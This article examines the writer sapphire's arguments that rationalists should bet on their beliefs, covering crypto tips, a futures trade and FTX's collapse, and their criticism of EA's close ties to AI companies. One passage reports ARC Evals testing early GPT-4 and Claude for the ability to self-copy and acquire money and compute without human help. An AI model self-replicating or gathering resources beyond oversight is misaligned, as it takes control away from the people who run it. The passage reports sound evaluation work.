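# Sapphire (deluks917) on rationalist and effective altruist community strategy

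## Who is sapphire, and where are these views recorded?

The pseudonymous writer sapphire, who used to post as deluks917, has spent years in two overlapping online communities, the rationalists of the website LessWrong and the effective altruists of the Effective Altruism Forum. They are known for a few LessWrong posts from spring 2021, which urged rationalists to bet more money on their beliefs, and for several years of comments criticizing the two communities' leaders, funders and dealings with AI companies. Sapphire argues at length in the posts, but most of the comments are only a few lines long, so readers have to piece together sapphire's views on AI strategy or charity reform from remarks made years apart.

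### Two communities and two forums

The rationalist community is a group of people around LessWrong and related blogs who try to reason better and worry about advanced AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. Its regulars put probabilities on their beliefs, look for biases in reasoning, and often settle disagreements with bets. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It started with advice on giving to the world's poor and later took up farm animals, pandemics, and the risks of AI.

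Many people belong to both the rationalist and effective altruist (EA) communities. A pseudonymous attendee who came to EA through LessWrong judged in *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024) that no other community shares as many members with EA as the rationalists do. The attendee also thought the two had grown apart in temperament and wanted a firmer separation. Sapphire writes on both communities' sites and tends to treat them as one. In a LessWrong comment, sapphire describes themselves as "a longtime community member" who is embarrassed by the communities' shared "inside game", the attempt to make AI safer by working in, funding or staying friendly with the companies that build it.

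The two forums share most of their software, and voting works much the same way on each. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. They vote separately on whether they agree, so they can upvote a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Users also earn karma from the votes on what they write, and the votes of high-karma users count for more. The EA Forum user sphor recalls getting strong votes worth five points each at around 500 karma, and found that absurd. One of sapphire's comments, on EA's excessive trust in its leaders, had 62 points in February 2026, but because of this weighting, far fewer than 62 people may have voted for it.

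In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, the organiser of a research fellowship invited its fellows to introduce themselves on LessWrong, since everyone needs a bit of karma to get started. LessWrong's moderators also screen what new users submit. One moderator, Raemon, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were sending in accounts of an emergent process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. LessWrong lists the posts it rejects on a public page.

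The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that runs the EA Forum and organises the EA Global conferences. The forum's moderators can warn users, suspend them, or scramble a person's name with a simple letter-substitution cipher to keep it out of search engines. They have given Sapphire a warning and a one-month ban.

### Who pays for what

Most of the institutions that sapphire criticises depend on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple are the main backers of Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has funded global health, farm animal welfare, AI safety and EA's own organisations. CEA, which runs the EA Forum, has long drawn a large part of its budget from Open Philanthropy, so Moskovitz's money largely funds the site where sapphire attacks his influence.

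Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does and recommends a small number of programmes, mostly in global health. In one EA Forum answer, sapphire credits GiveWell's founders with "truly amazing" work, including persuading Moskovitz to donate, and with a large share of all the good EA has done. The user AnonymousTurtle disputed the part about Moskovitz, arguing that he would have given roughly as much anyway. Sapphire criticises EA's leaders and the AI strategy they chose, but not the part of the movement, including GiveWell, that measures what charities achieve.

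For most of 2022, EA had a second large source of money, the Future Fund. It was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it made grants for AI safety, pandemic preparedness and related work until FTX collapsed that November. Sapphire applied to the Fund and recalls being asked about the project's possible downsides, including outcomes sapphire considered extremely unlikely, while FTX itself "was running a gigantic fraud". They do not say what the project was or whether the Fund paid for it. Sapphire is the only source for this account and may well remember the questions with some resentment, but it shows that they once sought support from the institutions they now advise others to avoid.

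LessWrong has a separate owner, the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. According to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, Moskovitz has vetoed grants for rationalist community building. In an undated comment, sapphire says they are sending their "funds/votes" to Lighthaven, which they call very well run and expect to break even eventually.

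### What sapphire says about themselves

Sapphire says they dislike arguing and would rather collaborate, but that EA is the one topic they find hard to leave alone, because they feel somewhat "responsible for" it and "invested in" it. They said this in a comment about Manifest, an annual gathering for people interested in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens. The organisers of Manifest (2024) counted 250 attendees at the first gathering, in September 2023.

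In the same comment, sapphire calls themselves "quite leftwing by manifest standards" and says they are probably "extremely pro-woke even by EA standards". The first is a low bar, since *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* counts eight special guests at the 2024 Manifest and its sister event LessOnline whom it associates with eugenics or with claims about race and intelligence. The second is a stronger claim because most effective altruists lean left. Sapphire still enjoyed the events, talked mostly about finance and prediction markets, and found that nobody pressed them to discuss politics.

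Money matters more to their standing as a critic. Sapphire says they have never had a high-paying job and have often had no job at all. Their wealth came from cryptocurrency, with a large gain in the 2021 boom and a smaller one in 2017. Both times, they say, they gave away half before tax, which is a good deal more than giving away half of what remains after tax. If someone gains $100 and owes $30 in tax, with no relief for donations, they keep $20 if they give half before tax and $35 if they give half after. Tax relief on gifts would narrow the difference.

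In the comment, sapphire gives no sums and names no recipients, and a pseudonymous donor's claims are hard to check. Elsewhere sapphire says they have donated more than most EAs, both in total and as a share of income. They say that keeping everything would have been selfish, but that they nonetheless have no "particularly great feelings" about how they gave. They brought up their giving while defending another critic of the movement, to argue that even annoying critics may be sincere. A user called Tristan W accepted this as a solid data point but considered both critics "more EA" than the average person, and so poor evidence about the movement's outside detractors.

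Sapphire also judges other people by how much they give. They once wrote that EAs do not donate a tenth of their income until they earn about a million dollars a year before tax. Henri Thunberg objected that some 8,000 people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10 per cent, and that very few of them could be earning a million. Sapphire then restated the claim as one about averages, saying that among pledgers who earn at least a given amount, the mean gift reaches a tenth of that amount only when it is around a million dollars. Jeff Kaufman looked at a chart Thunberg had posted, which seemed to come from a 2020 survey of EAs by the research group Rethink Priorities, and saw the pledgers' line cross 10 per cent just below $300,000. He also suspected that small gifts from lower earners had pulled the fitted line down for everyone else. On Kaufman's reading,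 sapphire is right that many well-paid members give little, but overstates the threshold more than threefold.

### The record and its gaps

A copy of sapphire's EA Forum profile from December 2025 shows 138 comments and 1,492 karma. Ignoring any karma from posts, that is just under eleven points per comment, which is respectable given how often sapphire tells the forum's readers that their movement has failed. The comment list from February 2026 starts with the same entry as the December copy, so sapphire appears to have added no comments in between.

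On LessWrong the central text is *The EMH is False* (2021). EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which sapphire takes to mean, in practice, that ordinary investors cannot reliably do better than a broad index fund. The site's *Efficient Market Hypothesis* topic page lists the post with 61 points and 83 comments. The same page lists Richard Meadows's 2020 defence of the hypothesis, *The EMH Aten't Dead*, with about three times as many points (194) but a similar number of comments (87).

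Sapphire made the reform arguments in the months after FTX's collapse, when many EAs were asking who ran the movement. *Doing EA Better*, a long critique that an anonymous group published as ConcernedEAs in January 2023, described EA as too homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. Sapphire took up the point about hierarchy in comments that winter, and wrote repeatedly about AI strategy from 2023 to 2025.

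| When | What sapphire wrote | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Before the November 2020 election | "Bet on Biden", a post urging election bets | Sapphire's own mention of it in March 2021 |
| 18 March 2021 | *The EMH is False* | Date on the post |
| 28 March 2021 | *Violating the EMH—Prediction Markets* (40 points) | Date on the post |
| 11 April 2021 | *People Will Listen* (88 points) | Date on the post |
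| Early 2023 | Comments on hierarchy and accountability in EA, and on Google's investment in the AI company Anthropic | Events under discussion |
| 2023 or later | The "inside game" comment | A reply mentions Pause AI, a protest group founded in 2023 |
| Mid-2024 | Comment on Manifest | The June 2024 conference |
| Late 2024 | Comments blaming EA for its part in an AI arms race | A US congressional commission's report of November 2024 |
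| 2025 | Comment on EA's turn towards AI | The careers charity 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AI in March 2025 |

Half of the table is inferred because stored copies of the comment lists have no dates. This is a serious problem for stock tips, though tolerable for political opinions. In *sapphire's Shortform*, for example, sapphire sets out a portfolio of seven technology and chip companies, with weights from 10 per cent in Microsoft to 20 per cent in the chipmaker TSMC, but without a date nobody can work out whether it beat the market.

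Both sites also shorten long comments in their lists, which can remove important context. The February 2026 list cuts off sapphire's comment about the cryptocurrency windfalls before it mentions the donations. The excerpt gives a very different impression from the full comment, because it shows only sapphire complaining about other people's greed and mentioning having made a large amount of money.

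The lists also show sapphire's remarks without the post or comment that prompted them. Stored copies of the LessWrong list mix in other people's replies, often without names, so it is easy to attribute a sentence to the wrong person. Sapphire writes fast, makes sweeping statements, and sometimes narrows them only when somebody objects, as happened with the million-dollar threshold. Readers therefore often need the replies to find out what sapphire is prepared to defend.

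Some of what they said never reached either forum. In *The EMH is False*, sapphire says that after the 2020 election they told people on "various discords" (Discord group chats) to bet against Donald Trump, and that they regret not posting the advice on LessWrong. The only public evidence of these tips is sapphire's own account, written in March 2021, after the bets had paid off. They have also posted on Facebook and Twitter.

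## Should rationalists have bet more money on their beliefs?

Sapphire thinks rationalists should have bet more money on their beliefs. *The EMH is False* answers the old taunt "If you are so smart why aren't you rich?" by saying that rationalists are smart but "were way too modest and did not bet on our beliefs". *People Will Listen* advises anyone who spots an opportunity to post explicit, easy-to-follow instructions and put up with the criticism.

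### Missed chances and small obstacles

Sapphire's main complaint is about bitcoin. In January 2015, when one bitcoin cost about $230, down 80 per cent from its 2013 high, the LessWrong user Ander posted *Why you should consider buying Bitcoin right now*. Ander argued that growing use, the cost of mining new coins and investors' pessimism made bitcoin a reasonable gamble for readers who could afford to lose all the money they put in. Six years later, with the price up roughly 250-fold, sapphire counted four votes for the post and 26 for a comment on it, and called this a "strong indictment of the community's collective rationality".

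The votes are weaker evidence than that. Several commenters objected that Ander relied on indicators any trader could see, and a reader can reasonably reject a poor argument for a purchase that later pays off. Sapphire also chose the example already knowing that the purchase had paid off.

Scott Alexander (2018), in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*, had better data, from a survey of his blog's readers. By December 2017, 15 per cent of those who had come to the blog from LessWrong had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, compared with 9 per cent of all readers. Three per cent of the LessWrong group had made over $100,000. Spending ten dollars on bitcoin in early 2011, when LessWrong first discussed it at 91 cents, would have been enough to make that much. Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F. The C is hard to judge because he had no comparison group, and libertarian programmers who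 never read LessWrong may have done just as well.

Alexander gave himself an F because he had agreed with the early advice to buy bitcoin but didn't act on it. He looked up how to buy it, found technical instructions that seemed like a lot of work, and gave up. Rationalists call this a trivial inconvenience, a small obstacle that stops many people from doing something worthwhile. Sapphire tells a similar story about a friend who wanted to put a few thousand dollars into the cryptocurrency Solana, found it difficult to buy, and missed tens of thousands of dollars in profit.

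*People Will Listen* therefore calls for complete plans, including when to sell. Sapphire likes to sell 20 per cent of a volatile holding every time its price doubles. Under that rule, a $100 stake that doubles twice leaves $104 in cash and $256 still invested, so the owner can no longer lose money overall.

Sapphire had already given this kind of advice in *Bet On Biden*, posted shortly before the 2020 election. Contracts on the betting site PredictIt that paid $1 if Joe Biden won cost about 65 cents, while Nate Silver's polling model gave him an 87 per cent chance. Sapphire assumed 80 per cent and calculated an expected return of 12.8 per cent in 16 days, after the site's fees but before tax. The fees raised the chance of a Biden win needed to break even from 65 to about 71 per cent. One Australian reader staked A$150, made A$85 and thanked sapphire. Another reader, who bet through a cryptocurrency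 platform, later paid about $150 in unexpected transaction fees.

Prices after the election are much stronger evidence of mispricing than prices before it, because a single result cannot show that the earlier price was wrong. FTX sold a token that paid $1 if Donald Trump was president on 1 February 2021, and traders valued it at 15 to 17 cents until 22 November and at 5 or 6 cents into January. Sapphire says anyone allowed on the exchange could have bet a million dollars against it.

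Some markets were beatable. A commenter who had co-founded a cryptocurrency hedge fund sensibly argued that large public stock markets are very hard to beat, while new or awkward markets are easier. But awkward markets also limit who can profit or how much. FTX barred Americans, and PredictIt capped the size of bets.

### A trade that paid by the hour

Sapphire's strongest example in March 2021 was a trade in perpetual futures that readers could still make. A perpetual future is a contract that tracks the price of a coin and never expires. FTX kept the contract's price close to the coin's by making one side of the contract pay the other every hour. If the contract had traded above the coin, people who had bought it paid people who had shorted it (sold it to profit from a fall) one twenty-fourth of the gap. Perpetuals mostly traded above their coins that winter because they were an easy way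 to bet on rising prices with borrowed money.

The trade had four steps:

1. Buy a coin.
2. Short the same amount of its perpetual. If the price rises, the coin gains what the short loses, and if it falls, the reverse happens.
3. Collect the payment every hour while the perpetual stays above the coin.
4. Close both positions when the gap disappears.

Suppose a coin costs $50,000 and its perpetual costs $50,050. The 0.1 per cent gap pays about $2.08 an hour, which is $50 a day or 3 per cent a month. Sapphire showed an account worth around $32,000 that had just received slightly over $5 in one hour. At that rate it would earn $840 a week, or about 2.6 per cent. Sapphire expected to earn at least 5 per cent over the next 30 days and estimated the worst loss at 1 or 2 per cent.

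That worst case left out counterparty risk, the risk that the exchange fails to return the money. Sapphire discussed it separately and thought a 1 per cent chance would not change the analysis. That is right on expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a trade earns 5 per cent a month and *p* is the monthly chance of losing everything. The trade breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 1.05 = 1, or when *p* is about 4.8 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk, the trader still gains almost 4 per cent a month on average.

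The Kelly criterion is a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. For this trade, the stake as a share of one's savings is (1 − *p*) − *p*/0.05, where *p* is the monthly risk. That is 79 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent, but only 16 per cent if the risk is 4 per cent. The trade has a positive expected value at both levels of risk, but a person who thinks the risk is 1 per cent when it is 4 per cent stakes about five times too much.

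Sapphire warned that the high payments would not last, and someone later confirmed in a comment under the post that they had not. One commenter, who had seen a gap of just 0.085 per cent on the rival exchange Binance, forecast a return of about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, a 17 per cent yearly chance of total loss would wipe out the expected profit.

### Betting on AI after AlphaGo

Sapphire also argued that rationalists should have bought AI stocks after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Over the next five years the chipmaker AMD rose 30-fold, Nvidia 15-fold and Tesla 14-fold. Intel only doubled, as did a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

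The result depends heavily on AMD, Nvidia and Tesla. An equal stake in each of the eight companies on sapphire's list would have grown about 9.4 times. The other five companies averaged 3.2 times, about the same as the general technology fund that sapphire lists at 3 times. A fund specialising in robotics and AI grew 2.5 times.

Commenters also doubted that AI had caused the gains. Nvidia and AMD had sold chips to cryptocurrency miners and video gamers, and few AI researchers used AMD's chips. One reader joked that pizza lovers could make an equally good case for Domino's, whose stock had risen 25-fold in ten years. Others objected that sapphire's comparison did not adjust for risk, since anybody can expect to beat an index fund by borrowing money to buy more of it.

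Nvidia's later record fits the thesis far better. Chips for AI data centres became its main business, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion, about fifteen times its value when sapphire wrote. An S&P 500 fund nearly doubled in that time, while Intel lost about a third of its value. Investors could make a lot of money by betting that AI would need many more chips, but they still had to choose the right chipmaker. Sapphire's undated portfolio had 15 per cent in Nvidia and 10 per cent in Intel. In another thread, *Semi-conductor AI stocks discussion*, sapphire asked believers in the efficient market hypothesis not to post, which kept out the people most likely to challenge the picks.

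### The dispute over FTX

Critics of the futures trade questioned the safety of the exchange, FTX. One recalled that in 2006 many institutions saw almost no risk in dealing with Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers, and asked whether FTX was really safer than a large investment bank. Sapphire replied that they were happy to take a favourable bet even if it cost them the whole stake 1 per cent of the time.

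In *Violating the EMH*, sapphire offered to bet that the trade would make money. A third party would set up an account to run the trade for six months. Sapphire would pay $2 for every dollar the account lost and collect $1 for every dollar it gained, and a failure of FTX would count as a loss.

The argument resumed in the comments on *People Will Listen*. A critic complained that sapphire had not answered the challenges about counterparty risk, and that the posts did not let a reader judge whether their author was "a genius versus a crank". Sapphire replied with an estimate that yearly losses were 1.6 to 2.75 per cent in decentralised finance, where software handles lending and trading in place of a company, and probably a tenth of that on exchanges. They asked for credible evidence of risks above 10 per cent a year, and invited the critic to name odds on FTX losing a substantial amount of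 customers' money within the next year.

That year ended in April 2022 with FTX still open, so sapphire would have won. FTX collapsed seven months later. *Sadly, FTX* recounts that somebody leaked the balance sheet of Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. It showed that Alameda held a lot of FTX's own token and might be insolvent if the token fell. Customers rushed to withdraw. Fortune (2022) quotes Bankman-Fried assuring them, about a day before the collapse, that FTX "has enough to cover all client holdings". FTX did not have enough, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

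On 23 November a user returned to the thread, reported a shortfall of at least $8 billion, and asked sapphire what those odds had been. The user listed other cryptocurrency firms that had failed that year, including Celsius, Voyager and BlockFi, and concluded that the risk had been well over 10 per cent.

That figure looks more certain in hindsight than it is. If there were ten exchanges of FTX's rank and one failed in the twenty months after sapphire's first post, the failure rate was 0.5 per cent a month, or around 6 per cent a year. At that rate, the 1 per cent allowance in *The EMH is False* is high enough if it covers a month. The estimate of a tenth of decentralised finance's losses, at most 0.28 per cent a year, was too low by a factor of more than twenty.

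Sapphire had reasoned from years in which exchanges rarely lost customers' money. But Mt. Gox, the largest exchange of its day, had collapsed in 2014, and a few such disasters account for much of the total loss. *Cryptocurrency is not all bad* cites Mt. Gox, the exchange Quadriga and the failures of 2022 to argue that FTX's fall was "fairly predictable". That is reasonable as a claim about exchanges in general, but few people foresaw FTX's failure in particular. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had put the chance of FTX losing customers' money at about 1.3 per cent.

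FTX's customers did much better than expected in November 2022. FTX had billions more than it needed to pay, according to a Bloomberg headline listed on the EA Forum's *FTX collapse* topic page. Under a plan that a court approved in October 2024, customers with claims of up to $50,000 received about 119 per cent of the amount they were owed from February 2025, and the estate paid larger claims in instalments. The estate could afford this partly because its liquidators had sold FTX's shares in the AI company Anthropic at a large profit.

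The court valued claims at the dollar prices of November 2022, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000, so customers who had just held coins missed the later recovery in prices. People in the futures trade were better protected because their two positions offset each other, leaving them with a roughly fixed sum in dollars. When FTX failed, they lost access to their money for over two years, then got it back with interest. That outcome was luck and doesn't show that sapphire's estimate was right.

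### How the tips turned out

Jonas V, another LessWrong user, later went back over twelve of sapphire's tips.

| Tip | Result by Jonas V's count |
|---|---|
| Meta DAO, a cryptocurrency token | +1,600% |
| Solana | +1,000% |
| Biden to win | +40% |
| Tokyo Olympics to go ahead | +32% |
| Second AI portfolio | about +30% against an index |
| Bitcoin and cryptocurrency rally | +22% |
| Perpetual futures trade | +20% |
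| Futures trade in decentralised finance | +15% |
| Microsoft, as a bet on OpenAI | about 0% |
| First AI portfolio | about −5% against an index |
| SAVE (Spirit Airlines shares) | −60% |
| BSC Launcher, a cryptocurrency token | −100%, with a question mark |

Jonas V calls the record "pretty great" and estimates that putting a tenth of a portfolio into each tip would have returned about five times as much as the broad market. The arithmetic is right, but the whole gain comes from Meta DAO and Solana. The other ten tips, combined in the same way, lose about 1.5 per cent. Sapphire recommends small stakes in bets with a huge possible gain, so a few winners should produce most of the gain, but two are too few to tell skill from luck. Jonas V also left many other tips unchecked.

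Solana shows how much returns depended on when people bought and sold. Sapphire recommended it at about $2 in January 2021, and in April, with the price in the twenties, still thought it "worth buying/holding". It peaked near $260 that November. A year later, Locke (2022), in *‘Ripping the Band-Aid’*, listed it among the projects hurt most by their ties to FTX, and by the end of 2022 it was below $10. According to Blockworks' *Solana’s origins*, it soon climbed back above $20 and then stagnated for much of the next year. A reader who bought in April 2021 and held on was still losing money two years later, but had more than quadrupled the stake by the end of 2025.

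The selling rule would have worked better than patience for the friends who bought at around $2.50. Solana doubled six times from there in 2021, so before the crash they would have taken out about $1,050 for every $100 invested, though they would also have had to keep that money off FTX.

### Should a community pass on tips?

Sapphire suggests some safeguards. They warn against staking so much that fear takes over, and want people to tell their friends about an investment before buying it, when they still risk looking foolish. But announcing a purchase beforehand can do little to prevent a bad one, and clear instructions make bad purchases easier as well as good ones. In *Violating the EMH*, sapphire announced a plan to buy the BSC Launcher token the next day, then added an update saying that it "seems scammy" and that they had sold.

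A bigger problem is that several of the tips could leave readers relying on Sam Bankman-Fried and his exchange, FTX. By April 2021 a reader outside the United States who followed the tips might have used FTX to bet against Trump, bet on the Olympics and run the futures trade, and might also have owned Solana. Sapphire knew that Solana depended on Bankman-Fried, and planned to sell most of their own holding if he abandoned it, adding "I hope I find out early!" In 2022 many effective altruists also came to depend on his grants. When friends share tips, they can all lose money at once, just when they might need each other's help. That is a good reason for a community to publish such trades with their prices and risks, and not to treat people who decline them as timid.

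The call to bet more also assumes that rationalists foresee events. Their favourite example is covid, but the dates do not support it well. *The New York Times* reported on 2 February 2020 that experts thought a pandemic increasingly likely. On 25 February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told Americans to prepare for severe disruption, and San Francisco declared an emergency. LessWrong's most prominent post telling readers to prepare appeared on 28 February.

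Some individuals were earlier. A writer at Econlib, who admits misjudging the virus in early February, credits rationalists with expecting serious trouble in the West and cites a 17 February tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, posted just before the stock market fell. Yudkowsky later bought shares at the bottom of the crash, and Wei Dai, another early LessWrong contributor, made a lot of money betting on the fall.

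Even so, people who predicted the crash also had to judge when to take profits or buy back in. Wei Dai's bet was up fiftyfold at one point, but it lost about 80 per cent of that paper profit and ended at roughly ten times the stake. Commenting on *The EMH is False*, the essayist Gwern described an acquaintance who had sold all their stocks before the crash and a year later had still not bought back in. They had missed a gain of more than 20 per cent, which Gwern had made by holding an index fund throughout.

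## Did working with AI companies backfire?

Sapphire wanted rationalists to profit from the AI boom, but thinks rationalists and effective altruists should never have helped start it. In comments from 2023 to 2025, Sapphire argues that the two communities gave the leading AI companies money, staff and a good reputation, and got very little control over the companies in return.

### Friendliness to power

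Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took about $300 million from Google around the start of 2023. That March, sergia's *Call to demand answers from Anthropic about joining the AI race* compared the company with FTX, arguing that both had grown with the community's support and then gone their own way. Sapphire replied that EA was never going to make such demands, because its "meta-strategy is about friendliness to (tech) power". EA gets its money from technology billionaires, recruits at elite universities, and values good relations with AI companies too much to oppose them.

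A user called Sabs thought this was a perfectly good strategy because EA would otherwise be largely ignored. sergia answered with the example of Russian medical charities that have to declare support for the government. They help a few patients, but their advertising can also persuade the public that the health service works.

Some evidence supports Sabs. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their signatures gave it much of its influence. But being heard by such people does not answer sapphire's complaint, which is about what EA cannot say to them.

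Sapphire exaggerates in saying that "all" of EA's funding comes from tech billionaires, since thousands of ordinary donors give through GiveWell and similar groups. Still, EA's dependence on tech wealth is growing. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that rising AI valuations would leave hundreds of people with billions of dollars to donate. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* expects this money to do good on the whole, but warns that after FTX the movement should be wary of growing by funding anything "vaguely aligned".

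Anthropic has been cooler toward effective altruism in public. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* quotes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, calling effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term".

### Where the companies came from

Sapphire also claims that "the top 2-3 current AI labs are all downstream of AI safety", meaning that they grew out of the efforts of people who feared advanced AI. In the same comment, sapphire doubts the stronger phrase "more than anyone". This seems to refer to a February 2023 tweet in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The early history of the companies supports much of this, though Altman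 may also have meant to tease a critic.

The first of these companies was DeepMind, founded in 2010. Its co-founder Shane Legg told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Legg and fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later funded much AI safety research, also invested early. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, people who hoped to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit found a home at DeepMind in the early 2010s.

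Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which helped bring about OpenAI. In a May 2015 email that came out in a later lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, so somebody other than Google should build it first. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant of $30 million over three years. OpenAI has since reported raising less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant made up roughly a fifth of its donations. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which included a seat on OpenAI's board, rather than from the money.

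The case is strongest with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. People in or close to the two communities led its first two funding rounds. Tallinn led the first, of $124 million, in which Moskovitz also invested, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million. When Google invested in Anthropic, Sapphire asked why a for-profit company would do that, and someone pointed out that Anthropic was also for-profit.

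OpenAI fits the claim less well, because Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was far larger than Open Philanthropy's grant. Some of the key technology also came from elsewhere. In 2017, Google researchers trying to improve machine translation developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Safety researchers did contribute at least one important technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 as safety work, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions the worry that this research sped up AI, and adds that safety activity contributed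 "to varying extents" to the founding of all three companies. Its author still puts the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm at about 60 per cent, but doesn't have much confidence in the number.

One reply to sapphire was that without these companies the same researchers might all be at Google or Meta, with "way less of a safety culture". DeepMind's researchers already work at Google. The reply also leaves out competition. OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google, and some of them later left and founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google had a capable chatbot and was in no hurry to release it. Anthropic also had one and held it back that year, but this did not stop the race once OpenAI released ChatGPT. With fewer companies, the researchers might have cared less about safety but had more time.

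### What the insiders got

On LessWrong, sapphire called the communities' inside game "genuinely embarrassing" and added "Quokkas gonna quokka". The quokka is a small Australian marsupial with little fear of people. On Twitter, it had become a joke about rationalists who trust everybody. One reader downvoted the comment, calling it incomprehensible.

An early promoter of the inside game gave a more useful reply. They wrote that working inside the companies probably teaches people more about how things work and what will matter next than outsiders can learn. They also doubted that the inside game was the communities' whole strategy, since Pause AI members were protesting outside OpenAI.

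*Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* includes further arguments for staying inside the companies. Researchers who eat lunch every day with a worried colleague may take the worries more seriously. Employees can blow the whistle, or at least leave a written record of their objections, and they are already in place if the company's politics change.

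People who oppose working with AI companies doubt that those who do it change the companies more than the companies change them. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suggests that people underestimate how far money and prestige will change their judgement. The commenter adds that nearly everyone thinks they exert more influence than they receive, although the two must balance across a group. MacAskill puts starting pay for some technical safety researchers at around $1 million a year, including shares.

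The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their work, lists jobs at AI companies. Remmelt, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, complained that its job board sent readers to the companies' vacancies without warning them of the dangers. The charity replied that safety research there can be the best career step for some people. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* takes a middle position, arguing that someone with a clear plan for dealing with OpenAI's culture might reasonably work there, but that a job board should not funnel people there because OpenAI has lost the trust it once had.

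OpenAI's history supports the critics. In November 2023 its board, which included two members with ties to EA, fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and both of those members lost their seats. If Open Philanthropy made its grant to gain a board seat, the seat turned out to be of little use when the board tried to remove Altman.

Insiders have had more success speaking publicly about what they saw. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and, as MacAskill notes, gave up a large part of his family's wealth to speak freely. That he had to do so also shows how hard OpenAI had made it for departing staff to criticise the company.

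Anthropic's record also makes it harder to defend working with AI companies. Safety-minded investors funded Anthropic, which wrote in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A year later it had become another leading competitor, releasing Claude 3 Opus and announcing that the model beat its rivals on most common benchmarks.

But good relations also let outsiders test AI models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, both companies gave early versions to ARC Evals, a nonprofit team that later became METR. The team checked whether the models could copy themselves and gather money and computing power without human help, and found that they could not yet do so effectively. A group that had spent years denouncing the companies would probably not have been given access.

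The companies set limits on the testers' access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the testers could not train the model further and did not have the final version that OpenAI released.

An Anthropic employee who works on making its models more capable has defended doing so on LessWrong. They think the work reduces the risk of human extinction on balance, but see about a 25 per cent chance that it is a horrible mistake. At those odds, the work is worth doing only if the good it would do if they are right is more than a third of the harm it would do if they are wrong. The employee was replying to people who had called AI company staff evil, not to sapphire, who criticises the strategy but sees "no need to blame anyone".

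### Should its promoters have retired?

In a LessWrong discussion of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, sapphire wrote that a serious EA movement would "clean house", and that everyone who had promoted working with AI companies should retire or be made to. Sapphire acknowledged that these people had their reasons, but said they "chose wrong and should not continue to be leaders".

One reader objected that such a rule would discourage leaders from making good bets that are likely to fail. Suppose a choice has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 3 and a 60 per cent chance of losing 1. On average it gains 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so a leader should take it. Yet the rule would remove 60 per cent of the leaders who did, and only about one in sixteen would remain in place after three such choices.

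Sapphire answered that leadership is about service, not personal gain. The objector replied that they had meant bets that are good for everyone, and that the rule would deter selfless leaders too. If keeping a good leader is worth *V* to the movement, the bet is worth 0.6 − 0.6*V* under the rule, and a leader who cares only about the movement should refuse it when *V* exceeds 1. The rule would also tend to leave cautious people in charge.

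This is a good argument against a general rule, but the objector later accepted that sapphire had meant something narrower. A single failure is also some evidence of bad judgement, though weak. If, for example, good leaders' bets fail 60 per cent of the time and bad leaders' bets 90 per cent, someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that a leader is good should lower that to 40 per cent after one failure and to about 23 per cent after three.

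Averages are also a poor guide to a bet that nobody can repeat. A funder who loses money on many small projects can make it back on the next one, but can't recover that way from a decision that may bring dangerous AI closer. Sapphire's demand would be much stronger if they showed that the promoters had good reason in 2015 or 2017 to expect this result, but Sapphire doesn't try to show this in the comment.

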